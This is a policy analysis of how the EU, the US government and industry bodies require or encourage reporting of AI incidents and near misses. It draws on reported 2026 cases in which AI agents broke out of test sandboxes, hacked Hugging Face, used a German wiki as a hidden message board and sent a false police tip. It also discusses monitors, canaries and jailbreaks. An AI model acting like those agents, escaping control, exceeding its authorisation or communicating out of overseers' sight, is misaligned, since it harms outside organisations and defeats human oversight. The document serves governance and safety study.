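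A broader rule would still depend on companies' willingness to report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations reasons to avoid reporting, and they call for systems that make filing easier. They also point out that the developer of an openly downloadable model often cannot see what happens when someone else runs it. The companies that build and operate agents may then be the only ones to notice a near miss, and a law that puts the duty on the model's developer would not require them to report it.

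## Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU also has a mandatory register, and OpenAI notified it of the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's AI Act, like California's SB 53, mainly requires reports of harm that has already happened. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers should report. The Code mentions near misses several times but does not require anyone to report one on its own.

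### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers (roughly, developers) of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* describes this as a risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyber offences, biological incidents or AI acting outside human control. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*), a tenth of California's threshold.

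These providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, in the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote:

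- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than California's, because an event can qualify without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage. But the event still has to lead to one of the four outcomes, and a near miss leads to none of them.

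Article 55 sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified 27 reporting provisions and found that most are similarly vague, naming a recipient but leaving the trigger, the deadline or both undefined.

### The reporting commitment in the Code of Practice

Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) supplies the missing deadlines. Companies that sign also agree to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting. They must also consider a list of monitoring methods, such as watching software repositories and public forums, but they do not have to use any particular one.

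The deadline for the first report depends on what the model led to, or what the company reasonably suspects it led to:

| Outcome | Days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

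Because the clock starts only when the company knows, these deadlines would not have shortened the months before Anthropic found its earliest break-in.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to authorities. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. California does not require companies to report a cause, so an EU report should be much more useful to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

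Companies must keep their documentation for at least five years. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, explains that the Commission thinks companies should record early signs of an incident continuously, because these signs are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time anyone notices the incident. The same records would help a company find its near misses.

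The five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches has an awkward legal basis. A breach is not one of the four outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions take priority. A company could argue that a breach that does no serious harm to property, health or rights is not a serious incident, so no deadline applies. A regulator could reply that the deadline would be almost pointless if serious breaches did not usually count as serious incidents.

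### Where the Code mentions near misses

Near misses appear nowhere in the Act, as the consultant Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out. He counts three mentions in the Code but overlooks one in the reporting commitment itself. There are at least four:

- Measure 1.3 calls for a full reassessment of a company's safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable.
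- Measure 2.1 uses information about both to identify systemic risks.
- Measure 7.6 gives near misses "involving the model or a similar model" as a possible reason to update the Model Report, in which a company justifies the risks of its model to the AI Office.
- Measure 9.2 asks for patterns connected to a serious incident, such as data on near misses.

The first three concern risk assessment. Only the fourth includes near misses in an incident report, and only as background to a serious incident. This information is not among the seven items in the first report, so the company can provide it later.

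A near miss can still reach the AI Office through an updated Model Report. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. It must then give the AI Office the new version, with a log of what changed and why, within five business days of confirming the update. This is the closest the EU comes to near-miss reporting, but it depends on the company deciding that the near miss was important.

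The failed escape attempt at OpenAI on 8 May shows how little this guarantees. The attempt was not a serious incident, and staff took no action at the time, so they were unlikely to treat it as grounds for an update. It could have appeared later as background in a report on the July break-in, but the Code asks for patterns found by monitoring models already on the market, and OpenAI never released the main model behind the break-in.

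### Signatories and the Commission's powers

OpenAI has signed the full Code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Anthropic and Google also signed in summer 2025, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and Meta declined. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, regulators assume that a company following the Code meets the matching requirements of the Act.

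A company that has not signed the Code of Practice has the same duty to report serious incidents under Article 55. It may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's fixed deadlines do not bind it, but it must persuade the AI Office that its own process is adequate and that it reported without undue delay.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than major fines in the first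 year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

The AI Office also runs an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a provider, including engineers and contractors. Unlike California's whistleblower protections, the channel is not limited to staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Victims have fewer options, because the AI Office's general complaints tool excludes Article 55 matters and the separate channel for those matters is open only to companies that build on a provider's model.

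### OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face

On 31 July 2026, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced this the next day, so it must have contacted the Commission within about a day. Under the Code's five-day limit, it would have had until 25 July.

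That first contact may have been only a briefing, followed later by a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but neither OpenAI nor the AI Office has published the report, its date or the provision it was filed under. The public learned the details from the two companies and from METR's investigation.

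Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably falls outside the reporting requirement. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 covers models already on the market. The most demanding tests usually happen before release, so on this reading the Act does not cover the stage when developers first discover what a new model can do.

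One main reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. The other is that the Act can apply if such an escape affects the EU market, which Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports as the view of a Commission official.

The other reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. This is a fragile basis for a duty to report, because only a few of the agents ran on that model, and the argument would not apply if OpenAI had tested only its research model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, likewise conclude that this event was reportable but that future ones may not be.

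The harm also has to be serious. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and the agents reached some private data, but OpenAI could have argued either way about whether this amounted to serious harm to property or a breach of data-protection duties.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

In another case, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German website, DseWiki, as a message board, separate from the one on OpenAI's own package server. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. The agents stored results, passed on answers and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

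Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, compares the event with the Act's four outcomes and finds that only harm to property arguably applies. Filling an abandoned wiki with agents' messages is much less severe than serious harm to property, so his reading is probably right, though no regulator has ruled on it. The event was still an important warning, because thousands of agents had found a way to communicate outside their test environment weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

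The case also shows that agents' actions are hard to judge one at a time, since a single edit to a wiki is trivial. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, written before these events, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) made a similar criticism of draft guidance for the Act's separate reporting duty on high-risk systems. They said the guidance assumed a single agent and a single occurrence, and they wanted it to cover harm that builds up through interactions between systems.

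News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Asked about it on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. The Next Web and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026), both drawing on Reuters, took him to mean a report on the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Regnier's quoted words do not name the event, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report.

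If OpenAI did report the wiki, it probably did more than the law required. Hennis suggests that one reason was a recital in the Code, under which reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that the company could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the event and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. That is plausible, but if the agents did no damage, OpenAI may not have been required to report anything.

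In both cases the AI Office had to rely on outsiders or on OpenAI to learn what had happened. OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before saying so publicly, according to Reuters.

### What happens after a report arrives

Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. When the Commission receives a report, it can ask questions, wait for the updates or use its formal powers, but it does not have to open a case.

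In the Hugging Face case, the Commission seems to have moved gradually from private contacts to formal demands. According to Hardwareluxx, which cites Euronews, it judged the information that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. By mid-October it had demanded more information about security, outside evaluations and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as an investigation. At that point the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

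The AI Office has limited staff for this work. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By 1 September the Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI companies, so staff have a lot to read besides incident reports.

The research organisation GovAI objects in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The text of Commitment 9 supports both points. The company investigates its own incident and sends the results to the authorities. The Commission has powers to check the company's account but does not have to use them.

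The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A summary might include a lesson from an incident, but the company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A near miss with "a similar model" may be a reason to update a Model Report, yet a company has no reliable way to hear about near misses at its rivals. A routine for passing on warnings would have been useful in July, when Anthropic briefed the Commission but Irregular's other clients learned of the faulty tests from Irregular.

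### Separating reporting from liability

Companies send their incident reports to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the Commission can fine them. They might report more candidly if the EU kept incident reporting separate from liability and had an independent authority investigate, much as US aviation divides reporting, investigation and enforcement between NASA, the NTSB and the FAA.

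Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this protection is much weaker than separating the investigator from the regulator. It stops a regulator from treating the act of reporting as a confession. However, the report still contains a chain of events and eventually a root-cause analysis, and Commitment 9 does not bar the Commission from using these as evidence. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to check every sentence. A separate investigator could promise not to pass on what engineers said, while the Commission could still penalise the company using evidence it gathered itself.

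Separation also has drawbacks. The AI Office may need details of a failure quickly so it can order a repair, and a victim may need them to claim compensation. A company could also try to shield damaging facts by putting them in a report. Aviation rules limit this problem by excluding accidents and crimes from their protections, but an event like the Hugging Face break-in is both an accident and a useful source of lessons.

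It is also uncertain how much fear of liability held back reports in 2026. OpenAI told the Commission about its most serious incident, where its legal exposure was presumably greatest, but filed no report on RubyGems, where the known harm was slight. This is more consistent with a narrow reading of the reporting threshold than with hiding incidents that could lead to a fine. Legal protection may make reports more candid, but it would not require companies to report near misses. Küsters points to aviation's independent accident investigations, which cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. Extending such investigations to AI models still in testing would probably help more with near misses than liability protection alone.

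### The case for confidentiality

A full incident report could be dangerous to publish. It describes the inputs that led the model to misbehave and the safeguards that failed, which could help someone repeat the attack before the company has fixed the problem. It also identifies victims, who may still be vulnerable, and may contain commercial secrets that a company would leave out of a public report.

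Early reports can also be wrong. For example, METR later corrected OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If every first report became public, companies might include only what they could already prove. Confidentiality lets them give the AI Office a tentative explanation and correct it in the next update.

These are good reasons to keep a report's contents private, at least for a while, but weaker reasons to hide that the report exists. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027, but Commitment 9 has no equivalent. Once a company has disclosed an event, the Commission could list the date and subject of its report without revealing how the attack worked. This list would have shown whether OpenAI reported the wiki.

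## The US federal guidance that defines a near miss

California and the EU mostly require reports of harm that has already happened. The US federal government has also asked developers to report near misses, but does not require it. On 16 October 2026, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. The agencies were NIST (which sets technical standards), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which works on national cybersecurity). A week earlier, a White House task force had told AI companies that disclosing incidents was "not optional".

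### Control incidents and control near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. These define the agents' task or keep it under human oversight, and some may be implicit. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that both official names begin with "SI" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI.

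The agencies distinguish a near miss from an incident by whether control failed, not by whether anyone was harmed. If an agent escapes from its sandbox and does no damage, that is a near miss in the ordinary sense, but the agencies would call it an incident. They use "near miss" for an earlier stage, when the controls are still holding or luck has stopped the agent from getting through them.

NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a computer system or its information. The agencies explain that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while an AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, but a control incident need not involve hacking, for example if an agent makes a payment or moves machinery without permission.

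"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. This excludes actions caused by a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. Because the agent is following the attacker's instruction, the agencies do not treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model deliberately trained to misbehave when it meets a certain trigger.

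This exclusion makes sense because a manipulated agent and an agent that crosses a boundary on its own are very different events, even though they can produce similar headlines, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Filtering what the agent reads might fix the first problem but would do nothing about the second. The drawback of the exclusion is that staff may not know which kind of event they have until they've investigated it.

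The definition is also unclear about cases where one agent's message leads another to attack, as may have happened on the message board that OpenAI's agents used. If an agent can count as an adversarial source, the second agent was acting on instructions. The whole event would probably still be a control incident, because nobody had instructed the first agent.

### Three cases under the definitions

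In a hypothetical case, an agent finds a flaw in the server that supplies its software and tries to use it to reach the internet. A monitor stops the run just before the agent leaves its test environment. This is a control near-miss if the agent had not got past any other control. If the agent had already taken administrator control of the server, the case would be a control incident even though the agent never got out.

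OpenAI's failed escape of 8 May fits the definition of a near miss better than that of an incident. A stricter reader could argue that the attempt itself broke the operator's policy and was therefore an incident, but then nearly every failed escape would be an incident and the near-miss definition would cover little.

In another invented case, an agent that sorts a company's email reads a hidden command from an attacker and sends the attacker a password. This is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, however much damage the attacker does with the password. If a filter blocks the outgoing message, the close call still falls outside the definition of a control near miss.

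In the third case, which is real, GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a server of attack code to the internet during the UK AI Security Institute's test. This was a near miss in the ordinary sense, but under the federal definitions it is probably a control incident, because the model went beyond what the institute had authorised.

The main doubt in the UK case is whether the action was "significant". The agencies list severity scores as future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. Two developers could therefore classify the same event differently, which would make their reports hard to compare.

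### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices | What the agencies recommend, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Staff readiness | Limit what agents can reach, run drills, and open a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Watch agents' reasoning and network traffic, and keep agents away from the logs |
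| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Preserve records, pause similar agents, and revoke any credentials the agents accessed |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the controls work |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Notify victims, share near misses with NIST and the NSA, and publish details where appropriate |

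Johnson calls the guidance the government's most detailed on cybersecurity for test environments (*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). The Vanguard USA reports that CISA says it is particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack fits that description.

The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also advise placing "canaries", hidden tripwires that alert staff when an agent goes somewhere it should not. A canary inside the outermost barrier could reveal a near miss in time to stop the run.

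### What a developer should learn from an event

The agencies ask developers to preserve model weights, earlier saved versions of the model, the test environment and network logs, as far as an investigation requires. National Law Review adds that developers should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant records of the agent's actions and written reasoning, along with any actions and tool calls that the system rejected. These rejected attempts matter especially for near misses, because a blocked connection may be the only trace of an attempted escape.

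People should then verify the key facts, and models from outside the original model's family should cross-check them. These checks are needed because a model can be too lenient toward the agents it reviews, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed agents at OpenAI. The developer should also check whether similar agents were involved or had got past the same controls.

The guidance calls for a root-cause analysis and an after-action report, an internal account of the event and the response. Before restarting, the developer should test whether its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. It should also record who decided to restart and what risk they accepted. At OpenAI in July, if the agents used a new route the second time, the controls might have passed a replay of the earlier escape. The separate check that outgoing connections are blocked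 would therefore have been at least as important as the replay.

Recovery is harder when the event happens during training. The agencies recommend that developers avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. For instance, penalising a model only when a monitor catches it might teach the model to avoid the monitor. There may be no easy way to rule this out, and a clean record after retraining would not be enough to do so.

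### Who should hear about it

Under the guidance, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those who were not its final target. National Law Review reports that developers should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders, and lessons with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers in the same supply chain. Anthropic's warning in July reached Irregular's other clients similarly. A rival that used a different contractor might not hear anything.

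A developer should first make any reports to the government that the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. It can then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a report about a compromised server might otherwise leave out the behaviour that other developers need to look for.

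The channel has named recipients but few of the other features a register needs to work. Neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA describes a deadline for voluntary reports, a standard form, a safe harbour or a commitment to share lessons with other developers. NIST is not a regulator, and neither is NASA in aviation. However, a developer considering a candid report would want to know who else in government might read it.

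The agencies also recommend telling the public where appropriate, as early as feasible. That leaves the developer to judge what is appropriate.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Five days later, Anthropic told the task force about several past incidents, including one in which a test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. The task force responded the same day with a statement telling all AI companies to disclose incidents "immediately", repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement in full. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare attempt by the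 administration to exert more power over the companies.

The statement seems to have no legal force of its own. It cites no statute or regulation, only a "memorandum of understanding" with the developers, presumably the White House accord that six companies signed in late September. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the accord's commitments as internal evaluations, outside audits, board reviews and regular meetings on safety standards. The list includes no duty to report incidents to the government.

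The task force's plans also suggest that no such duty existed. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force would have little reason to examine this if the statement already required such notice.

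Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or penalise companies that stayed silent. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton later said any AI wrongdoing would be a matter for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department. Those bodies can act if a company breaks an existing law, for example by deceiving consumers, but no one has identified a federal penalty for simply failing to report a control incident. The government can still pressure companies in other ways, especially companies that want its contracts.

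"Immediately" is also vague. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not find out until late September, and the police heard in early October. Even if Anthropic had told them on the day it discovered the tip, most of the delay would have remained. The voluntary guidance on monitoring addresses the delay before discovery, but the White House's demand does not.

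At its first meeting on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a reporting process. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* quotes the White House as wanting "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to ignore its safeguards, so this list includes events that the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes. "Early warnings" could include near misses, but the White House has not said so.

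The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. It has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report would be due in mid-February 2027 if the count began that day. In early November, Hoefer said the reporting system was still being built. Congress could impose a firmer duty to report on some companies. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

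### Why the demand and the guidance differ

The demand and the guidance came out a week apart but had different origins. The guidance began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which asked NIST to add AI to established methods of incident response. NIST held a workshop in May 2026, and members of an industry consortium it runs later commented on the practices. The task force issued its demand five days after it was formed, on the same day Anthropic contacted it about the misuse of government systems.

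The White House statement and the NIST guidance are also less contradictory than they look. Both ask for disclosure without a new law, which is consistent with the Trump administration's resistance to new AI regulation. But a developer still has a practical problem, because the White House might say it "must" disclose a control incident that NIST considers voluntary to share. The statement contains no clear demand to disclose near misses, so for those a developer has only the voluntary guidance.

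### Criticisms of the guidance

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote the guidance for developers, although about half of roughly 30 disclosed cases reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time. The guidance is mainly for developers, but they are usually best placed to prevent these events, and it does ask them to notify victims. Victims could still use advice on what logs to keep, since they may not notice a break-in when it happens, and their records could help check a developer's account.

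The Mitiga executive also criticises the guidance for excluding prompt injections and for leaving accounts and access tokens off the list of things to monitor. The exclusion makes little sense to a victim, who suffers the same damage either way, but a separate category still helps in finding causes. The second criticism applies only to the monitoring list, since the agencies recommend managing credentials and revoking those an agent has accessed and, according to ExecutiveGov, refer to separate federal guidance on protecting identity tokens. As a security company, Mitiga also has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims to improve their defences.

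National Law Review points out that the guidance does not mention legal privilege, the rule that lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court, and advises companies to consider having their lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports. This could protect a frank analysis from use in a lawsuit. But sharing a privileged document with outsiders can end the protection, so lawyers may advise against sending it to victims, NIST or another developer. The agencies could have reduced this conflict by suggesting a separate factual report that companies can share.

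National Law Review also expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, even though the agencies say the practices are not legal guidance. A victim's lawyer could ask why a developer had ignored published advice to keep logs or check its containment. That would give developers some reason to follow the voluntary document, particularly its technical precautions. They would have less reason to file near-miss reports, since a victim would have to show that a missing report contributed to the harm. The definitions may also appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires, which could affect developers sooner than a court case would.

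### NIST's plans and the first months of use

On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the workshop of 14 May, which had more than 400 participants. At the workshop, NIST proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may divide its main incident-response guide in a similar way. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B matters more for near misses, because an agent can misbehave without an attack.

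The workshop participants also wanted common report formats and clearer contract terms on when suppliers must notify customers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms would have been useful to Irregular's customers. The participants warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system may behave differently each time. The original logs are therefore more valuable than they would be for an ordinary software fault.

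NIST plans to update its guidance on logging and to examine how organisations share technical evidence. It also plans a community of interest for exchanging lessons, and will convene a consortium group for organisations that build and test highly capable agents. These groups might spread lessons faster than a new edition of the guidance, but companies may be reluctant to discuss a recent failure in front of rivals.

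No published account describes a developer using the reporting channel to report a near miss to NIST or the NSA since October. Developers may have sent some reports in confidence, and neither agency has published a count.

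## Voluntary exchanges and databases outside government

Companies can also share near misses with one another without going through a government agency. Six large AI companies have exchanged safety information under a private agreement since March 2025. In August 2026, an alliance started by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a much broader exchange for incidents involving AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, whose models broke into other organisations during Irregular's tests, take part in the private agreement, but none had joined Nvidia's alliance by October. Several public databases also collect AI incidents, mostly from news reports.

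### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since its launch in July 2023, it has had a mandate to set up trusted ways of sharing information about AI risks. It spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers before all the members signed an information-sharing agreement, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

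Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that whatever they share must fall into one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
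- Threats are attempts to get into a frontier model without permission or to manipulate it. Members can share who might attack and how.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits members to using the information for nine purposes: threat detection, safe model development, incident response, evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety policies, monitoring, and finding vulnerabilities in their own systems. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak, for example, Meta could use the report to generate training data to fix the same weakness in its own model, but not to make the model more attractive to customers.

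These limits make it easier for rivals to talk. A company that describes a failure in detail may give away commercial secrets, and competition authorities may worry when leading firms exchange technical information in private. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it describes them only in general terms and does not say whether members can contribute anonymously. It also does not mention a rule that members must contribute in order to receive, which Kolt and colleagues had suggested. Without such a rule, a member could learn from its rivals' failures without sharing its own.

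### Whether an agent's unauthorized action fits

Most of the Forum's examples involve people attacking or misusing a model. When an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the model is the attacker and the target is usually someone else's system, so the event does not fit the threat category.

"Capabilities of concern" is a better fit, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed both autonomy and skill at hacking. But near misses often reveal more about what a model will try to do than about what it is capable of doing. The agent that failed to reach the internet on 8 May showed that an agent with an impossible task might look for a way out, but it revealed little about OpenAI's most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI could have shared this finding as a "weakness" if a tendency to ignore limits counts as compromising a model's intended functionality.

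A willing member could probably justify sharing almost any unauthorized action under one of these two headings. The Frontier Model Forum would presumably approve, because it thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reports do. A reluctant member could just as easily decide that the event did not fit, and would not have to give a reason.

The fault in Irregular's tests is harder to classify. An internet connection left open in a contractor's test environment is not a flaw in a model, a threat to a model or a capability. Yet this was the warning Irregular's other clients most needed. Fixing their own systems is one of the nine permitted uses, so they could have acted on it, but the sender would first have had to interpret one of the categories broadly to share it.

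### What the sharing has achieved

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's early work involved material that was already public. It arranged briefings to tell researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports of people misusing its models. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

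In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum claimed that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not name an improvement or say how many items were shared, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Keeping the contents secret is reasonable because a jailbreak remains useful to attackers until every affected company has fixed it, but that reason does not apply to totals. Aviation's voluntary register, the ASRS, publishes its totals of reports and alerts without exposing any reporter.

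The claim is still plausible for jailbreaks, since a company that receives one can test it on its own model the same day. It is less clear that the Forum has helped with unauthorized actions by agents, which may depend on a particular server or a task that cannot be completed. None of the examples the Forum has given involves such an action.

There is no public sign that news of the 2026 agent incidents passed through the Forum. According to GovAI, the public heard about them from independent researchers, AI companies, breached organisations and government evaluators. This is only weak evidence that the Forum was not used, since a confidential warning between members might never become public.

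All four developers affected by the events at Irregular had access to the Forum (Google through Google DeepMind), but the only warnings anyone has described went through Irregular, the contractor. Irregular alerted OpenAI five days after Anthropic identified its own incidents, so a message through the Forum could have reached OpenAI up to five days sooner, though still too late to prevent the break-ins.

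A better opportunity probably came in June. By then, OpenAI's long-horizon model had most likely escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub. A confidential note about the escape might have prompted Anthropic to search its logs a month before OpenAI's public announcement did. But Anthropic might not have acted on it, because one odd run at a rival is far less alarming than an attack on a company everyone in the industry uses.

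The Forum's membership also limits what it could have done, since Irregular, Hugging Face and xAI do not belong to it. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments. It worries that members will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. A law like New York's RAISE Act could have this effect, because a company that has described an incident to its rivals would struggle to deny that it reasonably believed one had occurred.

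### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. On 4 August, contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other members published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduces the plan. The exchange would collect confidential accounts of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them.

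Members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system does one of the following, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

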